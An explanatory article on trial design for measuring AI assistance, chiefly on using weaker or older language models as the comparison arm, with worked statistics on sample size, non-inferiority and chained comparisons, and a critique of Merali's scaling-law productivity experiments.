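# Older and weaker language models as the comparison arm in trials of AI assistance

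## Why give the comparison group a weaker model instead of none

A trial of AI assistance measures how much a language model changes the work of the people who use it. Researchers divide volunteers into groups, give everyone the same task, let one group use the model and compare the results. The other group works without a model in most trials, but in a few it gets an older, smaller or cheaper one. Those trials measure how much a better model helps people who already have a worse one.

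In a hypothetical trial, 300 office employees each write a market report. A computer randomly assigns 100 of them to work without AI, 100 to use last year's model and 100 to use this year's. Graders score the reports out of 100. Each group is an *arm* of the trial, and the *comparison arm* is the group against which researchers measure the one they care about. If they care about this year's model, they could compare it with either the *no-AI arm* or the *weaker-model arm*.

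Drawing lots makes the trial *randomized*. If employees could choose, the keenest and most computer-literate would take the new model, and they'd probably have written better reports anyway. The rules for such trials come largely from medicine. *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), from the US drug regulator, the FDA, gives a control group (the medical name for a comparison arm) one major purpose, which is to separate the effects of the treatment from the effects of other things, including the expectations of patients and observers.

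Random assignment deals with the differences people bring to a trial, but not with those that arise later because researchers treat the arms differently. To prevent these later differences, drug researchers use *blinding*, keeping participants, graders or both unaware of who is in which arm. Without it, the FDA warns, patients who know they are on the drug may report better results because they expect to benefit, and observers may overlook improvement in patients who got nothing. An *expectancy effect* is a change in behaviour or results caused by participants' beliefs about their treatment. Drug trials usually guard against it with a placebo, a pill that looks the same as the drug but has no active ingredient.

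### What a no-AI arm leaves unequal

Nobody has a convincing placebo for a chatbot. Employees would quickly notice if their assistant produced nothing useful, and those without an assistant would know they had none. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 specialists who had run these trials and heard that blinding participants is often infeasible, because openly conversing with the model is central to the task. Graders are easier to blind, since researchers can remove the names from the reports and shuffle them. This protects the marks from a grader's prejudices, but employees who know whether they have a useful assistant may still behave differently while writing.

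A no-AI arm is still the default. Every study in a table of learning trials in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) has one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations, defines the whole class of trials by random assignment to conditions "with and without AI access", although it also lists an alternative tool as a possible control.

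Suppose the office trial has only a no-AI arm and an arm with this year's model, and the AI group scores higher. The model's ability could explain the difference, but people may also work harder for a while because a tool is new. This *novelty effect* fades, but a trial that lasts an afternoon will end before it does.

When the comparison group has no model, the AI group also has an extra window on the screen. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), an experiment with fraction problems, dealt with a version of this problem. Its AI group worked with a chatbot in a sidebar that disappeared for the test, which might have put people off regardless of what the chatbot had done for them. A repeat of the experiment therefore gave the 318 people without AI a sidebar too, with the solutions to some warm-up problems that everyone had already seen. This made the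 screens more alike, but it couldn't equalize what people thought they had been working with.

Believing that an AI is helping apparently improves performance even when there is no AI, but the measured effects are small. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, told participants that an AI was adapting a letter-recognition task to their stress levels, when in fact there was no AI. People responded in 604 milliseconds on average when they thought it was on and 611 when they thought it was off, with accuracy of 90.07% and 89.35% respectively. About half of them had been told beforehand that the system made people perform worse, and this group showed the same advantage. Practice made a bigger difference, with participants responding 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the session than in the first.

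Other experiments found smaller effects. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), a similar deception with word puzzles raised people's ratings of their own performance but did not change their error rates. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students use an ordinary computer mouse, sometimes believing that AI was steering it. The students expected to do better with the AI, but neither their performance nor their later ratings of the mouse differed.

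The tasks in these experiments are short and mechanical, so optimism can do little to change how well people perform them. An employee who believes in the assistant can act on that belief throughout a report, by asking it more questions or by leaving the thinking to it. The experiments may therefore understate the problem for office work. They do suggest that trials relying on people's own estimates of their productivity are more exposed to it than trials with blinded graders.

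*Principles and Guidelines* lists two ways in which participants who are given no model might react. They may lose heart and put in less effort (*resentful demoralization*), which makes the model look better than it is, or they may try to prove that they can match the AI group (*compensatory rivalry*), which makes it look worse. A researcher who has only the final marks can't tell which happened, or whether both did. Some participants may also cheat by using a chatbot anyway. One of the specialists whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected more cheating than in drug trials, because chatbots are easy to get, whereas a patient in the control group probably can't obtain the drug.

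Nobody has measured the combined size of these distortions for AI assistance, but researchers in neighbouring fields have dealt with them for longer. According to *When a Placebo Is Not a Placebo*, a paper on psychotherapy research, comparing therapy with no treatment or a waiting list overestimates its benefit, and waiting may even do patients some harm. The review *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies* covers 19 studies of brain training for older adults. Ten lacked an active control, meaning a comparison arm that gets some other real activity, and nine of those ten reported a positive result. These results only suggest a distortion, since the training may have worked.

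The no-AI arm has a decent defence, too. If the office buys the model, the staff will know they have it, and the excitement and the extra window will come with the purchase. Paskov and colleagues leave open whether expectation is a nuisance to control for or a part of realistic AI use. It's part of the answer for a manager who wants to know what will happen in the first month, but it makes it harder to credit the gain to the model's abilities.

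### What a weaker-model arm makes equal

Giving the comparison group last year's model, behind the same chat window, reduces or removes most of these differences. Both groups have an assistant and spend time typing requests, and nobody has to watch colleagues use AI without having it themselves. The researchers can truthfully tell everyone that they will work with an AI system without saying which one, so blinding is at least possible, which it isn't when the comparison group has no AI.

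Even when both groups get a model, they may expect different benefits from it. The psychologists Walter Boot, Daniel Simons and two colleagues argued in *The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology* (2013) that an active control isolates the treatment only if both groups expect to improve equally, and that almost no trials of psychological interventions meet this condition. Their example was research on video-game training, where expectations differed even though the comparison group also got a real activity. Simons explained in the Association for Psychological Science's *Placebo Effect Largely Ignored in Psychological Intervention Studies* that people who spend ten hours on a training program know what kind of training it was. Blinding is more promising with language models because two models can have identical interfaces. But a label with the model's name would undo the blinding,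 and a heavy user may recognise the weaker model from its answers.

Giving the comparison group a weaker model makes the comparison tidier, but it changes the question from whether AI helps to whether the better model helps more. The *access effect* is the difference in outcome between having a given model and having none. The *increment* is the difference in outcome between having a stronger model and having a weaker one. If the reports average 60 marks with no AI, 70 with last year's model and 74 with this year's, the access effect of this year's model is 14 marks and the increment is 4.

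Without the no-AI arm, the researchers would still find the 4-mark difference between the models, but they would find the same difference if the employees could have averaged 80 unaided and both models were making the reports worse. The FDA similarly distinguishes between trials to establish that a drug works and trials to compare two drugs, and it points out that two treatments will also look similar if neither has any effect.

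The increment also excludes some of the real help that the access effect includes. The 10 marks that separate last year's model from no AI combine real help from that model with any effects of novelty, belief and resentment. A placebo would have removed only those effects, whereas using last year's model as the comparison removes the real help as well.

Which number is useful depends on the decision. An employer whose staff have a basic subscription and who is considering a more expensive one needs the increment, to compare it with the difference in price. The access effect would overstate the value of the upgrade, because the staff already get much of that benefit from the basic subscription. An economist forecasting growth needs the access effect to estimate what happens as models reach people who lack them, and the increment to estimate what happens as existing users get better models.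 Adding up the access effects of successive models would count the same gain several times.

Choosing a comparison is harder for developers who assess risk. They use the word *uplift*, mostly of dangerous tasks, for how much better people do with a model than with a stated alternative. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, described the doubt that led to one biology trial. AI systems had begun to outperform experts on biology benchmarks in early 2025, but it remained unclear whether a novice could use them to do laboratory work that was otherwise out of reach. A comparison group with no model suits that question. But a developer about to release a model when many others are already available may want to know what the new one adds, which calls for a comparison group with an existing model. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees remarked that a control is "always relative to something",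 and an uplift figure means little unless the reader knows what the comparison was.

Researchers who give the comparison group a weaker model should also lose fewer of the people who rely on AI most, because those people give up less than they would with no model. People who use AI every day increasingly refuse to work without it, and METR (2026) found in a separate trial that programmers were declining to take part for this reason.

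### Three ways for a model to be weaker

The weaker model could be last year's model, a smaller model of the same generation, or a cheaper tier of the same product. The choice changes what the difference between the two groups' results means.

When the comparison group uses an older release, the trial measures the combined effect of everything the developer changed between the two releases, which may include the model's size, its training data, the tone of its answers and the requests it declines. An older model may also lack knowledge of recent events, which is a serious handicap for a market report but a trivial one for a grammar exercise. Older models can also change or become unavailable. One of the specialists interviewed by Paskov and colleagues had seen a model start to refuse more requests after an update, and the earlier version was no longer available by then.

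Developers often sell one generation of models in several sizes, built by similar methods at about the same time. A researcher who compares a large one with a small one holds the date roughly constant and comes closer to isolating the effect of size. Differences in speed can confound the result, because small models tend to answer faster, and an employee with a deadline may get through more drafts with one. The comparison also reveals little about progress over time. A new small model can outperform an old large one, so researchers can't treat a smaller model as equivalent to an older one.

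A product tier is an even looser comparison, because a product contains more than a model. Paskov and colleagues note that participants often get the model along with the provider's standing instructions, safety filters, plug-ins and other tools. A cheaper subscription might include the same model but cap daily requests or block spreadsheet uploads. The FDA advises checking whether patients got too low a dose of a drug before declaring it less effective than another. Similarly, if employees run out of requests by mid-afternoon, their reports are poor evidence about the model.

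Packaging alone can make a large difference to results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarizes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Compared with students without AI, those with plain access to GPT-4 did 48% better on practice problems, and those whose GPT-4 was instructed to give hints instead of solutions did 127% better. In a later exam without any help, students who had used the plain version scored 17% below those who had never had AI, while students who had received hints showed no detectable deficit. Both versions used the same model, so a trial comparing them as products would have found a large gap with no improvement in the model. That isn't a problem for an employer, who is buying the whole product, but an economist can't read the gap between two tiers as progress in the underlying models.

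## What the comparison estimates, and what it costs in sample size

Suppose the researchers in the office trial also time the employees. The market report takes 60 minutes on average without AI, 45 with last year's model and 42 with this year's. The new model saves 18 minutes compared with working unaided, but only 3 compared with the old model. A trial big enough to detect an 18-minute difference could easily miss a 3-minute difference.

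### Three potential times for each employee

Statisticians define these savings with *potential outcomes*, the results that the same person would get under each condition. Each employee's potential outcomes are Y(none), Y(old) and Y(new), the minutes the employee would take with no model, the old model and the new one. Nobody can observe all three, because an employee can write the same report for the first time only once. But since a computer assigned the employees at random, the average time in each arm estimates what the whole group would have averaged under that condition.

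The access effect of the new model, in minutes saved, is Y(none) − Y(new). Subtracting and adding Y(old) splits it in two:

Y(none) − Y(new) = [Y(none) − Y(old)] + [Y(old) − Y(new)]

The brackets contain the old model's access effect and the increment, so in the office trial 18 = 15 + 3. This sum holds however the models work. A trial needs all three arms to estimate all three savings, because a trial with two arms estimates only one of them.

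The notation assumes that "the old model" means one thing. Paskov and colleagues point out that this is hard to guarantee with language models, because developers update them during trials. If an update reaches everyone in an arm at once, the comparison may still be fair, but the researchers are measuring the effect of a changing product. If it reaches only some people, the arm no longer has a single treatment. The notation also assumes that employees don't affect each other. If someone with the new model emails a good outline to a colleague with the old one, the colleague finishes sooner and the measured increment shrinks.

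Finally, people given a model may not use it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting separate estimates for everyone assigned to a model and for those who used it. If a third of the employees in both AI arms never open the assistant, an increment of 3 minutes among users averages 2 minutes across everyone assigned.

### Adding belief to the equation

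So far, each outcome depends only on the model an employee has. To allow for expectancy effects, researchers can also make it depend on the model the employee believes they have. Vaccine researchers do something similar, because people who think they are protected may behave differently, for example by meeting more people. *Distinguishing immunological and behavioral effects of vaccination* (Stensrud, Nevo and Obolski, 2023) defines separate *estimands* (the exact quantities a trial is meant to estimate) for a vaccine's effects on the body and on behaviour. A related paper, *Natural direct effects of vaccines and post-vaccination behaviour* (2026), assumes that people in an unblinded trial believe they received what they were assigned, while everyone in a blinded trial is equally uncertain about what they received.

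In the simplest version for the office, belief saves a fixed number of minutes on top of whatever the model saves. If e(old) and e(new) are the minutes saved by what people in the two AI arms believe, then:

measured increment = true increment + [e(new) − e(old)]

Because the increment is small, even a slight difference in belief between the two AI groups can distort it badly. Suppose both groups know only that they have "an AI system", and this makes them work 2 minutes faster. Belief then accounts for 2 of the 15 minutes that the old model appears to save and 2 of the 18 that the new one appears to save, so it cancels from the increment, which is still 3 minutes. If the researchers instead put the models' names on the screen, and the employees who see the newer name speed up by a further minute, the measured increment rises to 4 minutes, a third more than the true figure. The same minute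 adds less than 6% to the new model's measured access effect.

Belief doesn't necessarily improve results, because employees who know they have the stronger model might check its work less carefully, which would save time but could lower their marks. The effect of belief may also depend on the model. If confident people ask more questions, and the new model answers each one better, confidence helps them more with the new model. Equal beliefs in both arms would still keep the comparison fair, but the result would apply only to people with about that much confidence. An employer will probably tell staff which model they have, so the increment after purchase could differ from the one in a blinded trial. Stensrud and colleagues make the equivalent point about vaccines, and show that the effects relevant to policy can differ substantially from the ones trials usually report.

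They propose also recording which treatment each participant believed they had received. Under certain assumptions, this lets researchers estimate the separate effects from an otherwise conventional trial. The question would be easy to add to the office trial, but the answers would need careful interpretation. An employee whose report went well may guess "the new model" for that reason, in which case the belief can't have caused the performance.

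### Why 3 minutes takes 25 times as many people as 15

Some employees write faster than others whichever model they use. Suppose the standard deviation of completion times is 20 minutes in every arm, so that roughly two-thirds of people finish within 20 minutes of their arm's average. Random assignment will, by chance, put a few more fast writers in one arm than in another, so researchers need enough people for these differences to mostly average out.

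They usually plan for a 5% two-sided test, which has a 5% chance of declaring a difference, in one direction or the other, when there is none. They also usually want 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it has the size they expect. The number of people needed is then:

n per arm ≈ 15.7 × variance ÷ difference²

The number of people needed per arm is 15.7 times the variance, divided by the square of the difference to be detected. The variance is the standard deviation squared, here 400. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². A difference must be at least 1.96 times its standard error (the typical size of the error due to luck) to pass the test, and the extra 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of reaching that threshold. The 2 accounts for the uncertainty in both arms' averages. A difference of 15 minutes needs 15.7 × 400 ÷ 225, or 28 people per arm. A difference of 3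 minutes needs 15.7 × 400 ÷ 9, or 698. Because the formula squares the difference, one that is a fifth as large needs 25 times as many people.

| Comparison | Difference | People per arm, 5% test | People per arm, 0.5% test | Chance of detection with 55 per arm, 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI and old model | 15 minutes | 28 | 48 | 98% |
| No AI and new model | 18 minutes | 20 | 33 | Over 99% |
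| Old and new model | 3 minutes | 698 | 1,184 | 12% |

The last column shows what a typical trial could do. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants, or 55 per arm if there are two equal arms. Detecting the 3-minute increment takes 1,396 participants, and only three of the studies had more than 1,000. With 55 people per arm, a difference has to reach about 7.5 minutes to be statistically significant, so the researchers would either miss the increment or report at least two and a half times its true value.

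The 0.5% column follows *Principles and Guidelines*, which recommends the stricter test for new claims about AI's effects but allows a looser one for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. It also advises researchers who have no earlier results to plan for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, which is 6 to 8 minutes in the office. Someone who planned for 6 minutes with the stricter test would recruit 296 people per arm and have about a 16% chance of detecting the increment. Planning for an effect that large is reasonable for access effects but too optimistic for a small upgrade.

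Finding out who benefits from the upgrade takes an even larger sample. To find out whether the upgrade saves junior staff 3 minutes more than senior staff, researchers have to estimate the increment separately in each half of the sample and then subtract, which quadruples the variance. *Principles and Guidelines* therefore recommends about four times the usual sample, which here means nearly 5,600 people.

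If an old model and a new one both help people, the difference between them is smaller than the difference between the new model and no model, so the trial needs a large sample. According to the FDA's guideline on control groups, the expected difference between two drugs is always smaller than the difference between the new drug and a placebo, but that assumes the older drug does some good. If the old model wasted people's time, the new model's advantage over it would be larger than its advantage over no model, and easier to detect.

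Researchers can reduce the number of employees they need by measuring each employee's speed on a similar task before the trial. If that speed has a correlation of 0.7 with the time taken on the report, adjusting for it removes about half the variance, and 356 people per arm are enough. They could also have each employee write one report with each model, so that slow writers affect both arms equally. But people who have tried both models may work out which is which, and the FDA suspects that blinding is especially fragile in trials where patients switch treatments. Employees may also carry over what they learned from the first model to the second.

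Some researchers think trials shouldn't aim for statistical power. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which ran volunteers through a test protocol, concludes that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies. It argues that regulators don't currently need a single yes or no and would learn more from a description of how AI changes what people do. That's a good argument for watching a small number of people closely, but it doesn't help anyone who needs the size of an increment, because chance affects the results of a small sample just as much whether or not the researchers run a test.

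### When the two models come out equal

Suppose the researchers recruit 698 people for each AI arm and both groups average 45 minutes. Both models may have helped equally, or neither may have helped. The task may also have hidden a real difference, perhaps because the employees spent most of their time waiting for a slow database. Drug trials have the same problem. Under US regulations since 1985, researchers who aim to show that two drugs are similar should explain why they think the drugs worked, according to the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016).

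A trial can miss a real difference by chance, so even "equal" needs a definition. With 698 people per arm, a measured difference of zero has a 95% confidence interval of about 2 minutes either way, and with 55 per arm the interval is more than 7 minutes either way. The European medicines regulator's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (EMA, 2025) requires the whole interval to lie within limits that the researchers justify beforehand. If the office will ignore any difference under 3 minutes, and the models really are identical, the trial needs 934 people per arm for an 80% chance of showing that any difference is within that limit. This is more people than it would need to detect a 3-minute difference.

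Drug researchers use the term *assay sensitivity* for a trial's ability to tell a treatment that works from one that works less well or not at all. Carelessness usually reduces it. The causes the FDA lists include patients who don't take the drug, patients who also take other medicines, and patients who would have recovered anyway. In a workplace trial of AI assistance, the equivalents are employees who ignore the assistant, employees who also use another chatbot, and experts who have nothing to gain from help. The FDA also warns that when every patient gets an active drug, assessors who know this may count borderline cases as successes. Graders who know that every participant had AI might be similarly generous. All these faults reduce the measured difference between the two models.

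A clear win for the new model settles the matter, because a trial that has detected a difference must have been able to detect one. When the models tie, a third arm with no AI helps a lot:

| No AI | Old model | New model | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 45 | 45 | Both models help, and the new one adds nothing measurable on this task |
| 60 minutes | 60 | 60 | Neither model helps, or the trial can't register help |
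| 40 minutes | 45 | 45 | Both models slow people down |

The tie at 60 minutes remains ambiguous. In medicine the third arm can resolve it, because the established drug has usually beaten a placebo many times. If it fails to do so again, the researchers suspect a problem with the trial. The same reasoning works for AI only if the old model has repeatedly helped people with similar tasks. Otherwise the researchers need to add something that is bound to help, such as a half-finished report, and check that it shortens the time.

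Even established drugs sometimes fail to beat a placebo. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on preventing migraine, reports a pooled estimate that about 21% of patients on placebo have their attacks reduced by at least half, with wide variation between trials. In a trial where the established drug does badly, an ineffective new drug can look just as good. Scharpenberg and Brannath (2023), in *Simultaneous confidence intervals for an extended Koch-Röhmel design*, note that evidence for the new treatment does not guarantee that the established one worked. They discuss a procedure that compares the two only if the established treatment first beats the placebo. In the office trial, the researchers would check that the old model beat having no AI before reporting that the new model was as good as the old one.

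The no-AI arm can be small. The FDA suggests making the groups on active drugs larger than the placebo group, because the difference between the drugs is harder to measure. By the formula above, comparing 15 people without AI to the 698 with the old model gives an 80% chance of detecting the 15-minute access effect. Adding those 15 people raises the trial's total from 1,396 to 1,411. With so few, the trial could estimate the size of the access effect only to within about 10 minutes, but 100 people without AI would narrow that to about 4.

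The EMA's draft calls three arms the scientific ideal in medicine, but notes that they are often hard to justify ethically when some patients would go without a drug known to work. Writing one market report without AI does an employee no harm, so this objection rarely applies to AI trials. Researchers do have to find people willing to work without AI, but they need only a few.

### Joining up separate trials

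Suppose one team compared the old model with no AI, another team compared the new model with no AI a year later, and nobody has compared the two models directly. Subtracting the first team's access effect from the second team's seems to give the increment. This is a *chained comparison*, and readers of biology uplift trials often have to make one.

The FDA considers comparisons between drugs across separate studies unreliable, because the conditions may have been quite different. The equation for potential outcomes shows what can go wrong:

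chained increment = true increment in the second trial + [old model's access effect in the second trial − old model's access effect in the first]

The bracket is zero only if the old model would have helped the second team's participants as much as it helped the first team's. Drug researchers call this the *constancy assumption*. *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting* (Julious, 2011) states it for two successive trials that share a treatment, whose advantage over placebo has to be the same in both. Researchers can't check this from the second trial alone, because none of its participants had the old model. At best, they can keep the population, task and time limit the same, along with anything else that affects how useful the old model is.

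Suppose the second team recruits faster writers, who take 40 minutes unaided. The old model would have cut their time by a quarter, as it did for the first group, to 30 minutes. The new model cuts it to 28. The second team reports a saving of 12 minutes and the first team reported 15, so the chained comparison makes the new model look 3 minutes worse than the old one, when it is 2 minutes better for these writers.

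Background conditions change too, not just the people. The FDA's example is a class of heart drugs called ACE inhibitors, which reduced deaths when doctors added them to the standard medicines of the time. Other drugs have since become standard, and the FDA says it doesn't know whether ACE inhibitors would still have the same effect when added to those. *A General Framework for Designing and Evaluating Active-Controlled Trials with Non-Inferiority Objectives* (2025) also lists changes in how doctors diagnose a disease and in the doses they prescribe.

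In trials of AI assistance, the no-AI arm changes over time. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risk, notes that search engines now include AI and that web pages increasingly contain AI-written text. People given "only the internet" may therefore get some help from a model. Some developers try to limit comparison groups to the online resources of 2023, but the standard warns that designers must still make many choices about such a group. Participants change too. One specialist whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected even the same people to perform differently six months later, because they would be more familiar with language models.

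Chaining also requires a larger sample, because the estimate includes the sampling error of both trials. If each trial has 28 people per arm, each access effect has a standard error of about 5.3 minutes, and the difference between the two effects has a standard error of about 7.6 minutes. Detecting a 3-minute increment with 80% power would take 1,396 people in each of the four arms. That is 5,584 people in all, four times as many as in a direct comparison, and the result could still be biased if constancy failed.

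Drug regulators accept chains, with safeguards. Streptokinase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks, had reduced deaths by 2.6 percentage points in placebo trials, and the lower end of the estimate was 2.1. When a newer drug, reteplase, came up for approval, a placebo group was no longer an option, so the FDA required a direct trial against streptokinase to rule out a loss of more than half of the 2.1 points. Reteplase passed. The method amounts to adding the two standard errors together instead of combining them in the usual way. In the office example, this would raise the total from 7.6 minutes to 10.7. The FDA says this extra caution can be seen as an allowance for imperfect constancy.

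### Minutes or percentages

The chained comparison with the faster writers goes wrong because it subtracts minutes. In the first trial, people using the old model took 75% of their unaided time, and in the second, people using the new model took 70%. Dividing 70 by 75 gives 93%, so people take about 7% less time with the new model than with the old one. This is correct for both groups, since 42 minutes is 93% of 45 and 28 is 93% of 30. The FDA also notes that ratios may stay steadier than differences when trials recruit people with different underlying risks. But which measure is steadier depends on how the model helps. If a model saved everyone the same 15 minutes of formatting, the difference in minutes would be constant and the ratio would vary.

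The choice between differences and ratios can also change which upgrade looks bigger. Suppose another task takes 60 minutes unaided, 40 with an old model and 25 with a new one. The old model saves 20 minutes and the upgrade saves 15 more, so progress seems to be slowing. But the old model cuts the time by 33% and the upgrade cuts the remaining time by 38%, so in percentages progress seems to be speeding up. An employer who pays by the hour should care about the minutes, while a forecaster might reasonably prefer the percentages.

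Success rates are even harder to compare. If an upgrade raises the share of people who complete a hard task from 10% to 20%, it doubles the successes and cuts the failures by 11%. If it raises the share on an easier task from 50% to 65%, it adds only 30% to the successes but also cuts the failures by 30%. The upgrade helped more on the hard task if researchers compare successes, but more on the easier task if they compare failures, so researchers who choose the measure after seeing the results can pick the more flattering answer.

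### No room left to improve

A measure can also understate an improvement when scores are already near its maximum. If a grader checks the market report for 20 required facts, and employees with the old model already average 19, the new model can add at most one. This *ceiling effect* makes a good upgrade look trivial. Timed tasks have a similar limit because some of the time can't be reduced. If employees need 40 of their 45 minutes to read the source material and type requests, a perfect model could save them only 5 more minutes.

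A no-AI arm doesn't reveal this problem. Employees without a model might average 12 facts, which would show that the task can detect improvement, but only between 12 and 19. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends checking for ceilings in a pilot study. For a comparison between models, the pilot should include the old model, because the unaided group will probably score well below the ceiling.

Harder tasks are the obvious remedy, but researchers who go too far and keep only the tasks on which the old model fails will find a large increment from which they can infer little about ordinary work. The FDA describes the same bias in drug trials that enrol many patients whom the older drug has already failed to help. Such a trial's result can be true for those patients but a poor guide for everyone else.

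### The next upgrade

Ceilings are one reason why an increment measured today is a poor forecast of the next one. The next increment, when a newer model arrives, will be Y(new) − Y(newer), and the office trial has measured only Y(new). The newer model may remove the step that still takes most of the time, or it may improve on something the employees never ask for. The employees may also have learned to ask for different things by then (prompt adaptation). *Principles and Guidelines* rules out generalizing automatically from one generation of models to the next.

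Repeating a small trial at every upgrade wouldn't solve this. Suppose five upgrades each save 3 minutes, and researchers test each new model against the one before it with 55 people per arm. There's roughly an even chance that all five trials will find no significant difference, even though the report now takes 30 minutes instead of 45. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this a "boiling frog" problem, in which gradual shifts in the reference point hide a large change in what AI can do. A trial comparing the first model with the last would need only 28 people per arm to detect the 15-minute difference.

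## Experiments that assign workers to many models of graded strength

Researchers can test a dozen models in one trial instead of running a new trial at every upgrade. In a *model ladder*, they randomly assign participants to models of graded capability and fit a line through the results. The slope is the average change in the outcome, such as the time saved per year of progress or per tenfold increase in *training compute* (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, a common measure of scale).

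AI developers fit similar lines to the performance of models working alone. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, these *scaling laws* have held while models grew by six orders of magnitude. But they predict technical measures, and value to users may not rise as smoothly. The report gives the example of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued even though its technical improvements were in line with the scaling laws. Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, has run two experiments to look for a scaling law in the work of paid professionals.

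The simplest version of the line is:

outcome = a + b × log₁₀(training compute)

The logarithm goes up by one whenever compute goes up tenfold, so b is the change in the outcome per tenfold increase. If employees in the office trial took 48 minutes with a model trained on 10²⁴ operations, 45 with one trained on 10²⁵ and 42 with one trained on 10²⁶, b would be −3 minutes.

Merali's second experiment had about 24 people per model, far too few to tell two similar models apart, but everyone who used a model helps to estimate the slope relating outcomes to compute. That slope may not reflect compute alone. Participants were randomly assigned to models, but the models with more compute may also have been newer or had better training data. A quirk in one model also affects all of its users, yet the standard errors treat participants as independent, so they probably understate the uncertainty in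 the slopes.

### Translators

For the first experiment, in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) recruited 300 professional translators from the websites Freelancer and Fiverr, fewer than the 336 planned in the trial's registration, *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* (2024). They translated short passages from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Everyone translated the first passage without AI, as a test of skill, and then five more with one of 13 models or, in the control group, with none. There were 1,800 tasks in total, and the last five took each translator about ten minutes apiece. Translators earned $10, plus $2 for each translation that three professional graders scored at an average of 6 or more out of 7.

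Access to any of the models cut the average time per task from 601 seconds to 414, or by 31%. The tables that relate compute to results leave out the control group (they cover 1,392 of the 1,500 later tasks), so they measure only the added benefit of a stronger model. A tenfold increase in compute saved about 51 seconds, or 12.3% of the average time, and raised grades by 0.25 points, or 0.18 standard deviations. Earnings per minute, including bonuses, rose by 16.1%. When Merali fitted the line to the logarithm of time, which gives very slow tasks less influence, the saving was closer to 9%.

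Slower translators gained more from increased compute. Merali split the sample at the median time for the unaided passage and found that a tenfold increase in compute cut the time by 21.1% in the slower half and 4.9% in the faster half. But both percentages appear to use the same average time as their base. The regression implies that with AI the slower half averaged about 600 seconds and the faster half about 233, so savings of 89 and 23 seconds come to 15% and 10% of each group's own average. The slower half therefore saved about four times as much in seconds but only one and a half times as much in percentage terms. The faster half's gain is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

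Translators also got much of the benefit from fairly small models. Merali estimates that a model trained on 10²³ operations would deliver 54.9% of the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the largest model in the trial, and that one trained on 10²⁴ would deliver 72.8%. If that's right, a trial comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the 10²³ model would have shown less than half of Sonnet's access effect, and a trial using the 10²⁴ model would have shown about a quarter.

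### Consultants, data analysts and managers

The second experiment, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), moved from translation to broader office work. It included over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, most of them from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit participants. Participants had to earn more than $40,000 a year and pass a screening survey that about 90% of applicants failed. They worked with one of 13 models, ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-5, or with none. The tasks took 26 minutes on average and included choosing a steel supplier, analysing a test of a website's checkout page and planning a response to an angry client. Each task paid $15, or $30 if expert graders gave the work at least 5 out of 7.

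Merali reports that access to AI raised earnings per minute (before bonuses) by 81%, from $0.69 to $1.24. But $0.69 is the constant in a regression that adjusts for profession and task. Without adjustment, people without AI averaged $0.98 and people with it averaged $1.47, an increase of 50%. Time taken changed much less. People without AI averaged 1,600 seconds, and those with it took 101 seconds less (6%), or 143 seconds less (9%) after adjustment. Neither difference is statistically significant.

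Average earnings per minute can rise much faster than average time falls because very quick finishers raise the earnings average a lot. Two people who complete a $15 task in 5 and 30 minutes earn $3.00 and $0.50 a minute, an average of $1.75. If both take 17.5 minutes, the average time is the same but each earns $0.86 a minute.

Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8% (p ≈ 0.04). The reduction was 10.7% a year for "non-agentic" tasks, which mostly involved analysis and writing. For "agentic" tasks, which required people to use other tools, such as spreadsheets, it was 4.8% a year and not statistically significant. The models were confined to a text chat with limited tools, so the agentic result measures how much a chatbot helps a person who is using such tools. It provides little evidence about AI agents that operate the tools themselves.

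The gap between the two kinds of task also nearly disappears when Merali adds controls for participants' background and experience with AI. The slopes become 10.4% and 9.6% a year, though the agentic slope still isn't significant.

### A third of the sample had no model

The 8% figure comes from a line fitted to time taken against the model's release date, in months since ChatGPT launched in November 2022. People without AI had no release date, so Merali assigned them zero months. The appendix confirms that the regression includes them. The analyses by release date cover about 475 people, while those restricted to AI users cover 316, so about 160 people, a third of the sample, had no AI.

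Including workers without AI in the trend line mixes the effect of having AI at all with the effect of having a newer model. Suppose a third of the employees in the office trial have no AI and take 60 minutes, a third have a model released in month 10 and take 48, and a third have a model released in month 30 and also take 48. The newer model is no better than the older one. But the employees without AI are plotted at month zero and have the longest times, so a line fitted to the logarithm of time against release month shows time falling by about 7% a year.

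How much of the 8% arises this way depends on the size of the access effect. If the two models in this example cut completion time by only 9%, as in Merali's adjusted averages, the spurious decline would be about 3% a year. It could be larger, because very quick finishers affect an average of logarithms more than a plain average. The mixing could therefore account for a good part of the slope, though probably not all of it. Merali could settle the question by fitting the same line to AI users alone, but the appendix has no table of that fit.

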